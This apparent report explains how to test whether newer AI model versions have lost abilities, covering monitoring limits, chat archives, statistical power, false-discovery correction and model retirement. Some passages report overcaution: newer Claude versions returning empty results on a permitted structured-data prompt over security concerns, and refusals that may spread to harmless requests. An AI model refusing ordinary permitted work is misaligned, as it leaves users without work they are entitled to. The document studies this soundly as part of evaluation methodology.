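Of these methods, only the algebra test shows whether answers got better or worse, and it doesn't measure translation or poetry. The others show only that something changed, so a bug fix can set off the same alarm as a serious loss. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap monitoring to decide when to run more thorough tests.

A monitor might also have missed the routing fault of 2025. Only about two of B3IT's 15 requests would have gone to the wrong servers in the fault's worst hour, and fewer at other times. Even two unusual answers would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

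A monitor that sent its own requests to the API would have missed the faults of spring 2026, because Anthropic found that the API was unaffected. Claude Code chose the effort level, added the length limit and specified which reasoning the API should delete. The monitor's requests would have used none of those settings, so it would have correctly detected no change in the model, even though programmers were right that their tool had got worse.

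To check a complaint about a product, a tester therefore has to use it as the user did, with the public build, its default settings and, for the reasoning bug, a session left idle for over an hour. Running the same tasks through the API with fixed settings then helps to locate the fault. If only the product's results have got worse, the cause is probably in the product layer. If the API's results have got worse too, the cause is more likely to be in the model or the servers.

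### Which losses do complaints catch?

Complaints worked best when a loss was sudden and affected something many people did every day. In 2025 and in spring 2026, users could say roughly when the trouble began, and many of them had the same tool open for hours at a time. Even then, fixing the faults took weeks. The record includes only losses that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many others went unreported.

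Small losses are much harder to notice. Suppose a programmer gives a model 20 tasks a week and it succeeds at 80 per cent of them. If an update lowers this to 77 per cent, the programmer will see about one extra failure every 12 days. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop from success rates alone, they would need about 2,900 tasks before the update and another 2,900 after it. Each set would take nearly three years. The complaints prompted Anthropic to investigate, but it needed a broader set of tests to measure the 3 per cent drop from the length limit.

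When a model declines slowly, users can't say when it got worse, and their complaints look much like the growing dissatisfaction that people show even with models that haven't changed. The loss of a rarely used ability is hard to detect for a different reason, which is that few people report it. If 50 people among a million users rely on a model to read old handwriting and one in ten of them reports a loss, the company will receive five complaints. Anthropic at first had trouble telling reports of a real problem from ordinary feedback even when the cause was a default setting that most users had kept, so a company could easily miss five complaints about handwriting.

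Losses can also stay hidden when nobody is watching the work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation, but in an automated process it may show up only several tasks later. By then, the person who finds the mistake may not know that a model was involved. If people have stopped using an ability, nobody will complain when it disappears.

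## How can abilities that nobody uses any more be tested for loss?

The six steps below are one way to look for losses in abilities that people no longer use. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, but nobody seems to have combined them.

| Step | Tried | Not yet tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List old tasks from chat archives, release notes, retired tests and user guides | Collecting old chats and sorting them by topic | Picking out abilities that may have fallen out of use |
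| 2. Find requests that have become rarer | Tracking broad topics over time | Tracking narrow abilities, and setting aside those that moved to other tools |
| 3. Give the tasks to new and experienced users at random | Assigning people to versions at random | Using tasks that people no longer bring to a model |
| 4. Run old prompts and plain requests on both versions | Replaying old prompts on many models | Tuning prompts equally hard for both versions |
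| 5. Sample repeatedly and correct for many tests | Taking ten or more answers per exam question | Correcting across a list of disused abilities |
| 6. Record turns, time and prompt length | Measuring time and prompt length in experiments | Measuring them for disused abilities |

### What did people use to ask for?

The best records of an unused ability date from when people still used it, because people today may have forgotten it or never known about it. Public archives contain millions of old chats. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62 per cent involved creative writing or help with writing, and 7 per cent involved coding. The archive covers 68 languages, so it can also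 suggest abilities that tests in English would miss.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes another million conversations, with 25 models. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), they come from sessions between April and August 2023 in which people were probing and comparing models. They are therefore better evidence of what people tried than of how often they needed it. *ShareChat* (2025) covers publicly shared conversations with five chatbots. People probably share answers that impressed or amused them, so these chats are a good place to find abilities but a poor guide to how reliable the models were.

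WildChat isn't representative either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the service was free and needed no account, so it may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned or people who wanted to push the model's limits. This matters less for listing abilities to test, since an ability only has to appear in the archive, but the list could miss abilities that mattered mainly to other kinds of users.

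Other records can fill some of the gaps. Notices such as OpenAI's *Model release notes* show which features a company announced and when it withdrew a model. Retired tests include correct answers and often old scores. Forum guides record workarounds and the tasks people used them for.

The tester then has to decide how broadly to define an ability. *CASPER* (2026) argues for testing groups of related items on which a model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly. A suitable group might be acrostics, poems in which the first letters of the lines spell a word. Poetry as a whole is too broad, because a model could get worse at one form and better at another, and a single poem is too narrow, because one failure may be bad luck.

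### Which requests have become rarer?

Researchers already track topics in these archives. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that the mix of topics in WildChat changed substantially over time, as people added personal and reflective conversations to practical ones. To find abilities that people no longer use, a tester would have to track much narrower kinds of request.

Some of the falls would be misleading. WildChat now has a larger edition with chats up to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39 per cent of its conversations begin with long, repeated templates, which became much more common after September 2024. One template makes the model a character in a group chat for a video game. Suppose acrostics always make up 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Once templates make up 39 per cent of all conversations, the share with acrostics will fall to 0.61 per cent,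 although people want them as much as ever.

A type of request can also seem to become less common because a model was unavailable. Zhao and colleagues suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because of its cost, so requests people made mainly to GPT-4 would have nearly vanished from the archive for those four months.

A tester should therefore remove the templates and count requests per returning user, which is roughly possible with WildChat's coded network addresses. If requests per user still fall, the tester should check whether people moved to another tool, finished a seasonal task or gave up after failures. If they moved to another tool, the ability can go lower on the list but should stay there, because some people don't have that tool.

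Outsiders can't do this for recent changes, because only the companies have recent records. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that the ShareChat collection ended in October 2025, so an ability that people abandoned in 2026 would still look active in both archives.

### Giving the old tasks to people

Since people no longer choose these tasks, the tester has to assign them. The design of the DALL-E experiments in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* would work for acrostics. Each person would get a name to spell and either the old or the new version of the model, without knowing which.

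The participants should include people who used to ask for acrostics and people who never have. Experienced users may remember workarounds that newcomers don't know. If newcomers do worse with the new version than with the old one, and experienced users do equally well with both, the experienced users' workarounds are probably masking a loss. The tester can randomly assign versions but not experience, so the two groups may differ in other ways too.

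This comparison requires many people. Suppose newcomers succeed 80 per cent of the time with the old version and 65 per cent with the new one, while experienced users succeed 80 per cent of the time with both. The tester would need about 250 people in each of the four combinations of group and version, or 1,000 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the groups respond differently. It therefore makes sense to run the prompts without people first, and then use this comparison only for the few abilities that seem to have declined.

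A tester who records only success would miss any loss that people make up for with effort, so the tester should also record how many turns people take, how long they spend and how much they write. Versions have to be compared on the same task, because the number of turns varies between tasks. In the Australian analysis, conversations averaged 1.05 turns for greetings and 1.39 for data analysis. Suppose people with the old version need 1.4 turns on average for an acrostic, with a standard deviation of 1. A study with about 100 people per version would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 1.8 with the new version. The tester should count anyone who gives up as a failure and record their time separately, since quitting early would otherwise look like fast work.

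### Running old prompts on both versions

Replaying old prompts on a large scale is feasible. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) ran WildChat's prompts on more than 50 open models, producing over a million conversations with each. This took about two months and 10,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. They wanted to produce training data, so they didn't look for abilities that had disappeared between versions.

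Testing an unused ability for loss would also take a plain request, the old workaround and a prompt tuned with equal effort for each version. Archived conversations can supply some of the workarounds. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that about 31 per cent of users' messages in WildChat were further attempts at an earlier request. For example, someone might have typed "write an acrostic for Margaret", which is the plain request, and then "no, check the first letter of every line", which is the workaround.

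Narrow tests of this kind can find losses that general progress hides. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared model versions on several aspects of Python programming and found that GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing import lines, which load other code a program needs.

Testers also have to read the failed responses to tell refusals from lost abilities. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial that ran the same prompts on several Claude versions. One prompt asked for structured data but left out some information. Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the data, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. An automatic scorer would have recorded all three as unable to do the task.

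The same trial shows why both versions should run at the same time. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the company's systems, although a single failure could also have happened by chance. If a tester ran the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, such a change could look like a difference between the versions.

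Some abilities will have disappeared because the company wanted them to. In WildChat, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after an OpenAI update on 27 June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues consider the main cause. Most of the toxic messages from users were sexual. A test that used those prompts would find a large but deliberate loss. The tester should report refusals that match the company's published rules separately, then try harmless requests on similar subjects to see whether the restriction has spread. OpenAI (2026) said in January that it was working on "unnecessary refusals", so it didn't regard every refusal as intended.

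New models may also have been trained on the old prompts. Zhao and colleagues used WildChat to train a model, and Feuer and Hegde built a training set with nearly 250,000 WildChat conversations. A new version trained on the test prompts may do well on those but badly on similar ones, which would hide a loss. A tester can check for this by writing new prompts of the same kind, with names that don't appear in the archive. If the old version does equally well on both sets but the new version does worse on the new prompts, its scores on the public prompts are probably too high. A loss is more convincing if it shows up even on the public prompts.

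### Who decides whether an old answer was good?

Graders today may have higher standards than the people who first read the old answers. Mixing old and new answers in a blind rating reduces this problem. But graders may also prefer the style of newer models because they have got used to it, and mixing won't remove that preference.

A program can check some tasks by the same standard for every version. For example, it can compare the first letters of an acrostic with the requested name, although this doesn't measure the poem's quality. For other tasks, the tester should write down what counts as success before seeing the new version's answers.

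AI graders also change between versions. When Yu and colleagues moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the newer grader was wrong where the older one had been right on 4.8 per cent of passages with direct instructions and 11.5 per cent with question-by-question instructions. A tester who graded the old answers with the older grader and the new answers with the newer one could mistake the grader's losses for the tested model's. The same grader should mark all the answers, and an open model is safer because nobody can withdraw the tester's copy.

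### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose the old version succeeds on 80 per cent of acrostics and the new one on 65 per cent. If the tester gives each version a different set of prompts, the number needed per version is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The number 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 prompts per version.

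Giving both versions the same prompts usually reduces this, because some names are hard for any model and the difficulty then affects both sides equally. If L is the share of prompts that go from right to wrong and G the share that go from wrong to right, the number is

n = 7.84 × [L + G − (L − G)²] / (L − G)²

In Cacioli's experiments, 21 to 28 per cent of exam questions changed reliably between versions. If a similar share of acrostics changes, with 20 per cent lost and 5 per cent gained, the test needs about 80 prompts. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts if success on one version is independent of success on the other. In that case 28 per cent would be lost and 13 per cent gained, and the formula would again give 135 prompts.

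Collecting several answers to each prompt also reduces the number of prompts needed, up to a point. Suppose half the variation in those paired differences comes from luck in single answers. Taking three answers per prompt and comparing the averages would reduce the number of prompts needed from 80 to about 53, and taking ten would reduce it to about 44. No number of repeats could bring it below about 40, because the prompts themselves differ. Ten answers to each of 80 prompts are therefore less informative than one answer to each of 800. Repeats are most useful when old prompts are scarce, as they will be for a rare ability.

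They also don't require a large laboratory. Cacioli collected 80,000 answers from small open models on one consumer graphics card.

### What happens when someone tests 40 abilities?

If a tester checks 40 abilities at the 5 per cent significance level and none has changed, on average two will still appear to have changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 87 per cent. Some false alarms will look like gains, but a tester searching for losses will probably notice those that look like losses.

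A false-discovery correction limits the share of false alarms among the results the tester reports. The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, starts from each test's p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the versions were equally good. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit equal to its rank times 0.05 / 40.

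Suppose the acrostic test comes out as expected, with 80 prompts, 16 losses and 4 gains. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 12² / 20 = 7.2 and a p-value of 0.0073. The table shows the eight smallest of 40 invented p-values. The other 32 are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0058 | 0.00625 |
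| 6 (acrostics) | 0.0073 | 0.00750 |
| 7 | 0.0300 | 0.00875 |
| 8 | 0.0410 | 0.01000 |

The tester finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value, which gives six in this case. On average, at most 5 per cent of the results accepted this way should be false, as long as the tests are roughly independent. Without a correction, all eight results would be accepted. A stricter method, which holds every test to 0.05 / 40, would accept only the two with the smallest p-values.

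The acrostic result passes the correction only because the test pairs the prompts. If the tester ignored which prompts matched and compared 64 successes out of 80 with 52 out of 80, the p-value would be about 0.034, which is significant at the 5 per cent level for a single test but not after the correction.

The correction also makes real losses harder to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting below a limit of 0.0075, the paired test needs about 125 prompts instead of 80. WildChat can supply that many only if people asked for the ability at least once in every 8,000 or so conversations. For rarer abilities, the tester would have to write new prompts or rely on repeated answers. The tester should also retest accepted results with fresh prompts, because the largest apparent losses are partly due to chance.

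### Can anyone still run the old version?

These tests require access to the old version, which testers no longer have for many closed models. WildChat's conversations came from six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two of them produced about 71 per cent of the conversations, and OpenAI shut both down in September 2024, according to its *Deprecations*. OpenAI scheduled the last of the six to shut down on 23 October 2026. It shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026, so outsiders can't rerun the image experiments that showed how people adapt their prompts.

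OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before closing generally available models and at least three months for specialized ones. Previews may get only two weeks, and OpenAI may give less notice for any model when safety or compliance requires it. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for two versions of GPT-4o, which seems to fall short of the six-month promise, and its list gives no reason. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model closes.

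Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. In *Model deprecations*, the company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. Retirement dates can differ on other companies' cloud services, so a retired Claude version may remain available there for a while.

Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is much cheaper, but outsiders can't test a stored model. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Paid users can still choose it after its retirement in January 2026, and researchers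 can apply for access through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes clear that Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models.

OpenAI has faced public pressure to make a similar promise. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaign to save GPT-4o. In July 2026 a coalition asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI hadn't responded by October.

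Open models avoid most of these problems because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them. Testers still need to save the software that ran the model, since a different program or chip can change some answers. For a product such as Claude Code, they would also need the hidden instructions and default settings.

If the old version is no longer available, its archived answers are the best remaining evidence of what it could do. The tester can grade them alongside the new version's answers to the same prompts, including prompts the old version failed. Keeping only the prompts it got right would make even an identical version look worse. The archive usually has only one answer per prompt, so this method needs more prompts than a live comparison with repeated answers.

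It is better to prepare these tests before a version is retired. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a frozen set of tests and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the main documents change. The set would consist of important tasks and past failures, so it could miss an ability that once worked well and that few people now use. Adding some old tasks each year would help, as would storing several of the old version's answers to each one while it is still available.

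### Is it worth testing abilities that few people want?

Running the prompts is fairly cheap. Testing forty abilities with 125 prompts each, in three wordings, with three answers per prompt and two versions, would require 90,000 answers. At the average speed in Feuer and Hegde's project, this would take about seven hours on one H100 chip. Larger models that reason at length would take much longer, but even at 5 cents an answer the total would be $4,500, not counting the tuning. Human participants would cost more, since paying 1,000 people $4 each, the basic fee in the DALL-E experiments, would come to $4,000 for a single ability.

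Low use is a poor measure of how much an ability is worth. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in January 2026, it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is several hundred thousand people. Some paying users had earlier told the company they needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas. A petition described by 量子位 objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Usage had therefore fallen partly because the model was hard to reach.

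A company doesn't have to test everything in an archive. It could start with abilities for which a failure would do serious harm and the user would be unlikely to notice, such as translating medical instructions into a language the user can't read. Acrostics are less urgent to test because users can check the first letters themselves.
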